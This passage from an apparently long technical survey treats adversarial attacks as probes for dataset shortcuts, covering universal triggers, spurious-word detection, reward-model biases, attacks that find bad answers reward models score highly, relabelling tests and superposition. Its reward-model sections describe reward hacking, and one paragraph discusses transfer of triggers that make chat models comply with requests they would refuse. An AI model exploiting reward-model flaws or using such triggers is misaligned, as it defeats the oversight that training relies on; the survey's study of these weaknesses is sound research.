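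Word statistics explained much less on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Each trigger surrounded a false answer, chosen in advance, with words found by the search. These triggers made the model return exactly the false answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. Some of the surrounding words often appear next to real answers in the dataset, as "because" does for "why" questions, but others never do. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words alone, the best of twenty did only slightly better than inserting the false answer by itself.

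A second, more informative test cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded every time for three of the four question types and 96% of the time for "why". The model seems to pick any phrase of the right type, such as a date, and make little use of the rest of the question. This is a useful finding about the model, but it doesn't identify particular words in the dataset that someone could fix, as the SNLI result does.

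### Do triggers transfer between models?

The SNLI words worked on a model that was not used in the search, which fits with all three models having learned the same patterns from the same data. Later research has found transfer less dependable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied triggers meant to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Transfer was inconsistent across 13 open models and failed even between two sizes of Llama 2. However, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that a five-token trigger reduced a newer model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and that some triggers transferred easily to other models.

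Meade and colleagues' results mean that a researcher who wants to know what a particular model has learned should run the search on that model. The results don't undermine the SNLI finding, because chat models differ in their training data and safety training, and the attack had a different purpose.

### Separating genuine words from shortcuts

A list of influential words mixes genuine ones, such as "terrible" in a review, with spurious ones, such as the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, proposed a way to separate them automatically, in three steps:

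1. Rank words by importance. The method uses the model's attention scores, which indicate how much each word contributes to the final representation of the text, and marks down rare words.
2. Compare the ranking with one from another dataset for the same task. "Good" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, but a director's name matters only for films. Words that are much more important in one dataset become suspects.
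3. Replace each suspect with similar words and measure how much accuracy changes. This step is needed because "delicious" is also specific to one dataset, although it is a genuine sign of a good restaurant. If the model has learned its meaning, a synonym should work equally well. If swapping one director's name for another changes the predictions, the name is probably a shortcut.

The third step resembles an attack, but it doesn't search for the worst replacement. It assumes that a reasonable model should treat the two words alike.

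Wang and colleagues asked three crowd workers about each word on the resulting lists. A word counted as a true shortcut if the workers judged that it did not determine the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 words that were true shortcuts by this definition.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
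| Restaurant and business reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step improved the score unless it was already perfect, but two thirds of the words on the final list for films were still wrong. The workers judged only whether a word was genuine. The evidence that the model relied on a word comes from attention scores, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can misrepresent how a model reaches its decision.

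A second test checked the method against a known answer. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using a dataset that earlier researchers had altered so that gender predicted the occupation. The researchers had also listed 12 gendered words that a model should ignore. The method ranked six of them in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

Masking the shortcut words brought small and mixed gains. When Wang and colleagues masked them during training, a classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, but one trained on film reviews got slightly worse on electronics reviews. In the biographies, masking narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

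The comparison in step 2 works only if the second dataset lacks the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, object that it rarely does when the shortcut comes from an annotation method that both datasets share. If crowd workers wrote two inference datasets under similar instructions, negation would predict contradiction in both, and the comparison would classify negation as a genuine feature.

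Their own method needs no second dataset. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the hypothesis exceeds a certain length. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, one language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, another checks the edit, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

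On MNLI, another inference dataset, this produced ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and three forms of word overlap. A universal trigger can't reveal a reliance on overlap, but a program can check for overlap by comparing the two sentences. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model used the pattern that combined absolute words, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the dataset. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a given model has learned.

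Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on sentiment classification, where the words that predict the label are mostly genuine evidence of sentiment. None of the 13 patterns they could test turned out to be a shortcut, which is the right answer, although they tried only one model and one training run. The edits are a weak point because removing one pattern can change something else in the text. The method also misses anything a short program can't express, such as topic or style.

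### Reward models and their preferences

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. It learns from human preferences, in the form of a prompt x with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training usually minimises the loss

−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

where R is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer scores higher, whatever the reason. If people tended to choose longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length.

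Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because RLHF searches for high scores, it can exploit a reward model's mistakes much as an attack would. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*SteerRM* (2026) lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting among the superficial features that reward models pick up, and notes that many of these models do little better than guessing on hard tests that control for style. The direction of the preference varies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models scored longer answers lower in mathematical reasoning.

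A researcher can look for unreliable features in preference data before training a model. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of their method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting rather than particular words, and they mostly indicated rejected answers. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. This pattern may be partly a core feature, since refusing can be the correct response to a dangerous request. The test didn't include a reward model, so it shows which shortcuts the data contains but not whether a model would use them.

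### Searching for bad answers that score well

An attack on a reward model has to find a bad answer that scores highly. The score is easy to check, but confirming that an answer is bad would normally require human judgement of every candidate, which is too slow for a search that tries many thousands.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as a substitute. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximise

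R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)

while keeping R₁ above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the second one, and λ is larger than 1, with values of 8 to 12 in the experiments. Disagreement between reward models is a reasonable sign of a bad answer only when it is large. In a simulation where the true quality was known, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the answers that Adv-RM found.

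The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as a success if the reward model preferred the answer that people thought was worse. For comparison, they trained a language model against each reward model in the usual way, but for much too long.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Excessive ordinary training | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
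|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

People judged only 50 examples per method, so these figures are approximate, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another.

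Adv-RM is better at finding the faults of one model than at finding faults in the data. Suppose that two reward models learned from the same preferences, and both overrate long answers. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 2 − 20 = −18 for an answer that both models score 2, and 1 + 30 = 31 for an answer that the first scores 1 and the second scores −3. The search therefore avoids weaknesses that the two models share, such as a bias from their common training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

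Excessive ordinary training was a weak attack, but it may be the better probe. In the simulation, it often produced good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. These count as failed attacks because the answers aren't bad, but a researcher could check the preference data for a bias towards formatting.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that answers be readable. Against the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, their search found meaningless text with an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random tokens scored −3.4, so the model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. The text they found is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the scores, but it has no feature that a person could name and trace to the preference data.

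*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for features that can be named. It generates possible reasons for a reward model's preferences and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six patterns that one reward model seemed to favour, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. It then used these results for repair, fine-tuning reward models on training data built to counter the patterns.

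### Feeding the answers back into training

Bukharin and colleagues used the bad answers from their attack as a defence. They paired each one, labelled as rejected, with an ordinary answer that scored above average, labelled as chosen. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, probably because the bad answers were too similar to each other.

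Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. Their best performance rose only slightly, and so did the reward model's score on ordinary test pairs, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF. It does not require anyone to read the bad answers or identify what is wrong with them. A researcher who wanted to use these answers as a probe would have to do that, and then check whether the same pattern separates chosen from rejected answers in the original data.

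Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, stay closer to adversarial training for images because they edit existing answers. They also don't have to define a bad answer. An attack succeeds if edits to a rejected answer make it outscore the chosen one, or if inserting a random sentence into a chosen answer raises its score. Training adds a penalty whenever an edited answer scores higher than the original. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with accuracy on unedited pairs in the last column.

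| Edits used in training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Several kinds combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training against one kind of edit gave limited protection against the others, a problem that also affects adversarial training of language models against misuse. The attacker had a generous limit of 512 steps, and even plausible word swaps needed more steps after combined training (83 on average, up from 49). The benefit carried over to RLHF, where a language-model judge preferred answers from models trained with the more robust reward model by 46% to 43% in one setting and 46% to 40% in another. The remaining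 comparisons were ties.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a firmer definition of failure for reward models that check reasoning step by step. A generator turns correct steps into incorrect ones, and the reward model has to catch them.

Removing one named feature can create a problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter but also more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. When the model was trained without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

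Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias to another feature. The difference appears only in the answers that a language model learns to write for the repaired reward model. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimising at least two starting models against the repaired reward model, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers as well as correctness.

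## Does an attack reveal the dataset or only the model?

A perturbation that fools a model may exploit a pattern that predicts the label throughout the dataset, or a quirk of one network's parameters that has no counterpart in the data. Both kinds of perturbation can look like noise, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by eye. The difference matters because cleaning the dataset helps only if the pattern is in the dataset.

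*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes the two possibilities as two worlds. In World 1, the model gives a large weight to a feature that carries no information about natural images, and an attacker changes the prediction by slightly altering that feature. Adversarial examples are then bugs, which better training might remove. In World 2, the attacker flips a feature that helps classify new images, so a model that learns everything useful in its data remains vulnerable to attack.

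### The relabelling test

Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the idea of non-robust features, devised an experiment that can separate the two cases. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always picks the next class in the list.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack so that the classifier assigns the image to the target class. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which pays for about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels on every colour value.
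4. Label the attacked image with the target class and discard the original label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled images.
6. Measure its accuracy on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Under the next-class rule, for example, every dog is labelled "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. Guessing would score about 10% on either dataset.

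| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked images, next-class labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

These are accuracies at the end of training, because any validation images from the relabelled set would also have had wrong labels and could not be used to choose the best stopping point. The CIFAR-10 classifiers did about as well on a newer set of test photographs, scoring 55% with random labels and 44% with next-class labels, so the result does not depend on one test set.

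### Why success means that the perturbations carry label information

When an attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "frog" and the photograph is relabelled "frog", the new classifier could associate three things with that label. The first is the visible dog, which would lead it to call clean dogs frogs. The second is a pattern peculiar to the first network, which clean photographs of frogs do not contain. The third is a pattern that real frogs share, and only this one helps the classifier recognise a clean frog. If the new classifier does much better than guessing under the next-class rule, at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns of the third kind.

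The earlier example with three features shows how this can happen even though every training label is wrong. Without the background, two features remain: the shape, which averages ±2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the texture, which averages ±0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attack moves both by 0.5 towards the wrong class, which then becomes the label. Measured against the new label, the shape averages −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the texture averages −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. The best linear classifier for the relabelled data therefore gives the shape a weight of −1.5 and the texture a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20. On clean images, measured against the correct label, its score averages −1.5 × 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 3, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so it classifies 88.5% of them correctly.

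Suppose instead that the texture averages 0 in both classes and that the original model relied on it by mistake. After the attack, the texture averages +0.5 in the direction of the new label, and training on the relabelled images gives it a weight of 50. On clean images the texture adds only noise, while the shape still points to the wrong class, so accuracy falls to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. With next-class labels, a score far below guessing suggests that the attack exploited a bug in the original model.

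Random target labels give a weaker test of whether non-robust features are useful, because a classifier trained on them can also succeed by using robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature starts with no correlation with the new label, and the attack gives it a small positive one. A new classifier can learn this correlation and apply it to clean images, where the feature strongly predicts the class. If the targets instead swap the two labels, the attack only changes the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so a classifier that relied on the feature would choose the wrong class for clean images.

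Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on clean images when trained with random labels and 6.81% when trained with next-class labels. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features could leak too. Because next-class labels produced less measured leakage, the 43.7% from those labels is better evidence than the 63.3% from random ones.

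Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the next-class classifier followed the visible object. It gave clean images their correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. When they generated the attacks with an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. That network makes little use of non-robust features, so attacking it adds few of them to the image, and the new classifier learned to label the visible objects as the next class.

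A successful relabelling test shows that a pattern predicts the label in this dataset, but a researcher needs other evidence to judge whether the pattern is core or spurious. Engstrom and colleagues mention a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a second model trained on its labels can learn the same association and do fairly well on a test set where frogs do sit on green. A metal token on a chest X-ray could pass the test in the same way if the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images.

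### A dataset rebuilt from robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the images, to find out whether ordinary training on a different dataset would produce a robust model. They took an adversarially trained network and read off g(x), the outputs of its last layer before the class scores, for each training image x. They then started from a different image, chosen at random, and altered its pixels until the network responded to it as it did to x:

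minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r

The resulting image x_r keeps the label of x and contains the features of x that the robust network uses. Everything else comes from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

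| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The top three rows use ordinary training, so the robustness in the third must come from the data. That robustness is partial, and adversarial training did much better on both clean and attacked images. Some of the gap arises because the rebuilt images look somewhat different from real ones. In one version, accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 62.5% on test images rebuilt the same way and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

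Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with stronger attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. One classifier kept 14.4% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and 12.4% under AutoAttack. Lower figures are to be expected, because this budget allows a total ℓ2 change of about 0.87, which is larger than the budgets in the table. A more serious problem appeared when they trained networks on rebuilt images by other methods, such as self-supervised learning. With the least robust of four methods, accuracy under attack was 0.23%. Restricting a dataset to a robust model's features therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on it will compute those features robustly.

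The rebuilt dataset shows that changing the data can remove some of a model's vulnerability. But rebuilding is not a general way to clean a dataset, because if the robust network relies on a background, the rebuilt images will contain it too.

### Attacks that carry no label information

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks on purpose to fail the relabelling test. He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10, along with ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting points. For an image x with correct label y and target class t, his attack minimises

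L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Lowering the loss on f moves its prediction towards t, and lowering the average keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. If real members of class t share a pattern that most networks recognise, adding it to the image would raise the average, so the search tends to avoid that pattern and the perturbation it finds is mostly specific to f.

The attacks worked almost as well as PGD on the network they targeted, but not on a newly trained one. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns are for a classifier trained on attacked images labelled as the next class. They show how often it assigned clean test images to their correct class and to the next class.

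| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With Nakkiran's attacks, the new classifier learned the visible objects under their wrong names. These are clear cases of what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls adversarial bugs. The PGD rows also support World 2 less than the original experiment did. Under the ℓ∞ attack the classifier followed the visible object more often than the perturbation, so this can happen even with a standard attack. The budgets differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues (8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2), so the percentages can't safely be compared directly.

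Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule classifies the images perfectly, even when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but training continued until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image, because memorising the wrong labels had made its decision boundary very irregular.

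In this case the attack exploits a bug in the model that comes from a fault in the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the networks do not become vulnerable without the label noise or the overfitting. A dataset can therefore be faulty even if a perturbation fails the relabelling test. Failing the test only means that the perturbation itself shows no pattern worth looking for, and a check for mislabelled examples may be more useful.

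The original researchers accepted Nakkiran's result, since they had never claimed that every attack exploits a useful feature. They also saw it as support for a link between label information and transfer between models. They had attacked a ResNet-50 to make the next-class dataset, then trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from the dataset were also the ones that the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend, since they do not transfer and models learn nothing from them.

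Testing for transfer is therefore an easy first check when using attacks as a probe. A researcher can train a second network from a new random start and apply the perturbations to it. Perturbations that fool only the first network are probably bugs, and the researcher can discard them without trying to interpret them. The search could also penalise such perturbations, which would reverse Nakkiran's method and should favour patterns that several networks have learned from the data.

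The relabelling result also implies that people can miss a flaw in a dataset when they inspect it by eye. Nakkiran notes that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class and leave the labels correct. The images and labels would all look right to a person, but by symmetry with the original experiment, a classifier trained on them would assign clean images to the previous class about 43.7% of the time.

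### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a classifier, but doubt that this makes them real features of the images. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless planted pattern that also predicts a label. In their view, a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They tested supervised learning and three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning (used in SimCLR), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden parts of an image) and diffusion (which removes noise from an image).

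They built robust and non-robust datasets using the method of Ilyas and colleagues. For each paradigm, they trained an encoder, a network that produces representations, on each dataset and used a linear classifier on top of it to recognise the classes. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the feature's cross-paradigm usefulness.

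On CIFAR-10, this measure was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. The two kinds of feature had looked almost equal in the original supervised experiments. Attacks also transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised network and a contrastive one, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

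Part of this result may come from how the datasets are built. In a non-robust image, the visible content comes from a random photograph and is unrelated to the label, while the pattern that predicts the label is faint. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels. If its task is to fill in missing patches, representing the visible photograph helps much more than representing the faint pattern. The encoder's output then gives the linear classifier little information about the label, even if the pattern predicts it perfectly. Li and colleagues partly address this by extracting non-robust features from the self-supervised models too, and these also failed to transfer. The finding is still consistent with a pattern that exists in the data but that only some training methods learn.

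This matters less for a probe than for the philosophical question of what counts as a feature. A hospital's token would be an unreliable feature even if only supervised classifiers used it. But a probe of a supervised model gives little indication of what a self-supervised model has learned from the same images, so a researcher who plans to train by another method would need to probe a model trained that way. Li and colleagues also use "shortcut" for any feature that works under only one training paradigm, regardless of how the feature relates to the label's meaning. Fine detail in an animal's fur could meet their description and still be a core feature.

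### Superposition

Both worlds leave out how a network stores its features. A layer with d neurons can represent each feature as a direction in a space of d dimensions. Up to d directions can all be perpendicular, so that the network can read each feature without disturbance from the rest. To store more than d features, it has to let some directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

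aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the total change in a feature's reading caused by other features that overlap with it. It is usually small because an ordinary image contains only a few of the features a network represents, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by 0.05. Changing only the target feature moves its reading by 0.05. If 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, changing them too adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the reading moves by 0.30, six times as far.

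Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. Such a network stores more features when those features are rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it fell temporarily at the point where features settle into pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, lowered the number of features per dimension. In the networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

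Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real image networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which they read as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that untested confounds limit the reconstruction measure. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that the effect of adversarial training varies, since networks with simple tasks and ample capacity become robust by expanding their features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see how its robustness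 changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, derived the attack that interference should produce and compared it with the attacks that PGD finds. Their simplest network receives numerical evidence for each of k classes, compresses it into m dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions for the correct class and the target class, the best ℓ2 attack is proportional to

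Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD's perturbations closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

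The data still affect attacks, because networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and varied how strongly the input features were correlated. Without correlations, each network arranged its features differently, and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. When features were correlated in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network arranged its features in almost the same way, and transfer reached 98%.

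Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the class scores. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The two-dimensional network is an extreme case, with an accuracy of only 58.7% on unaltered images. However, strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the penalty grew, the representation shrank from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible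 cause.

On this account, a perturbation can look like noise because it combines many features that have little to do with the target class. A researcher who finds traces of a ship in an attack towards "car" should not infer that the model uses ships to recognise cars. Averaging over many images may not help, because in the simple network the best attack depends only on the two classes and is the same for every image. An attack's transfer between networks is also weaker evidence about the dataset, since networks trained on the same data may share an arrangement of features as well as the features themselves. The more direct check is to change only the suspected pattern and see whether the prediction changes with it.

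Superposition is consistent with the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier can learn about clean images from attacks because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. The perturbations would then carry label information that is hard to trace to any one pattern in the dataset.

### Which features adversarial training drops

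*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis had shown that adversarial training reduces superposition but had not explained why. Elimadi used the same small network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and set in advance which features would be robust by multiplying 30 of them by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. Elimadi then counted a feature as dropped if the network gave it almost no weight.

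Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none, so the network could represent all 100 features and dropped the weak ones only under adversarial training. Fewer features then shared the 20 dimensions, which explains the fall in superposition.

The match is exact partly because the two groups in the experiment are so different. When features are active 10% of the time, a strong one has a value of about 5.7 and a weak one at most 0.2, while the attack budget is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore completely overwhelm a weak feature but only slightly change a strong one. Dropping a weak feature also adds very little to the loss, because the squared error is about 900 times smaller than for a strong one. The network is trained to reconstruct its input, so there are no labels, and "non-robust"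 here means only "small". Elimadi acknowledges that this approximates the original idea and leaves tests on real networks to later work.

If real networks behave similarly, the choice of model limits what an attack can reveal about the dataset. Attacking an adversarially trained network produces perturbations that are easier to interpret, but that network may not use the faint traces of a hospital's image compression that an ordinary network uses. A researcher looking for non-robust features should therefore attack the ordinary network.

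### Relabelling with plausible counterfactuals

Changing the type of perturbation in the relabelling test also changes what the new classifier learns. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, used plausible counterfactuals, which are small changes that alter a classifier's decision while keeping the image typical of the target class. For an image x and target label t, their method looks for the x′ that minimises

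‖x′ − x‖₂² + γL(x′, t) − τq(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₀

The squared distance keeps the change small, and L moves the classifier's prediction towards t. The function q estimates how typical x′ is of real images in class t. The last term counts the altered input values, so it favours changing only a few. An ordinary attack has no equivalent of q and can produce images unlike any in the dataset.

Sadiku and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images. They attacked the training images towards random target labels, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the attacked images with those labels. The table gives its percentage accuracy on clean test images.

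| Training images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 86.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.0 | 61.7 |
| Counterfactuals without the plausibility term | 88.6 | 63.0 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5 | 76.1 |

On Waterbirds, training on plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ordinary training and lowered overall accuracy by about one point. Heat maps suggested that the classifier relied more on the bird and less on the background. On a second dataset, of big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 83.1% for ordinary training. The researchers claim higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training only for Waterbirds.

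The gain is hard to attribute for two reasons. The targets were random, so robust features could leak into the perturbations as Goh described. The network was also pretrained, so it could already recognise many features of birds and may have needed only a weak signal to use them. But both conditions also applied to the other perturbations, which did worse on the smallest group than ordinary training did.

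All four kinds of perturbation passed the relabelling test. Overall accuracy stayed within about three points, but worst-group accuracy ranged from 56.6% to 76.1%. The PGD perturbations contained plenty of information about the labels, but much of it probably concerned the background. Researchers who run the test on a dataset with a suspected shortcut should therefore score the new classifier separately on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

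## Confirming a suspected shortcut and repairing the data or model

A probe produces a hypothesis about the model and its dataset. If the perturbations for many pneumonia images concentrate in one corner, the model may be using the hospital's metal token. But the probe may also be faulty, the model may react to any change in that corner, or the pattern may be specific to one trained network. The following five tests, done in order, rule out such explanations.

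| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Plant a known shortcut and see whether the probe finds it | The probe cannot detect shortcuts of this kind, or reports them in models that have none |
| Compare with random changes of equal size | The model reacts to any change that large |
| Repeat with other random seeds and architectures | The pattern is a quirk of one trained network |
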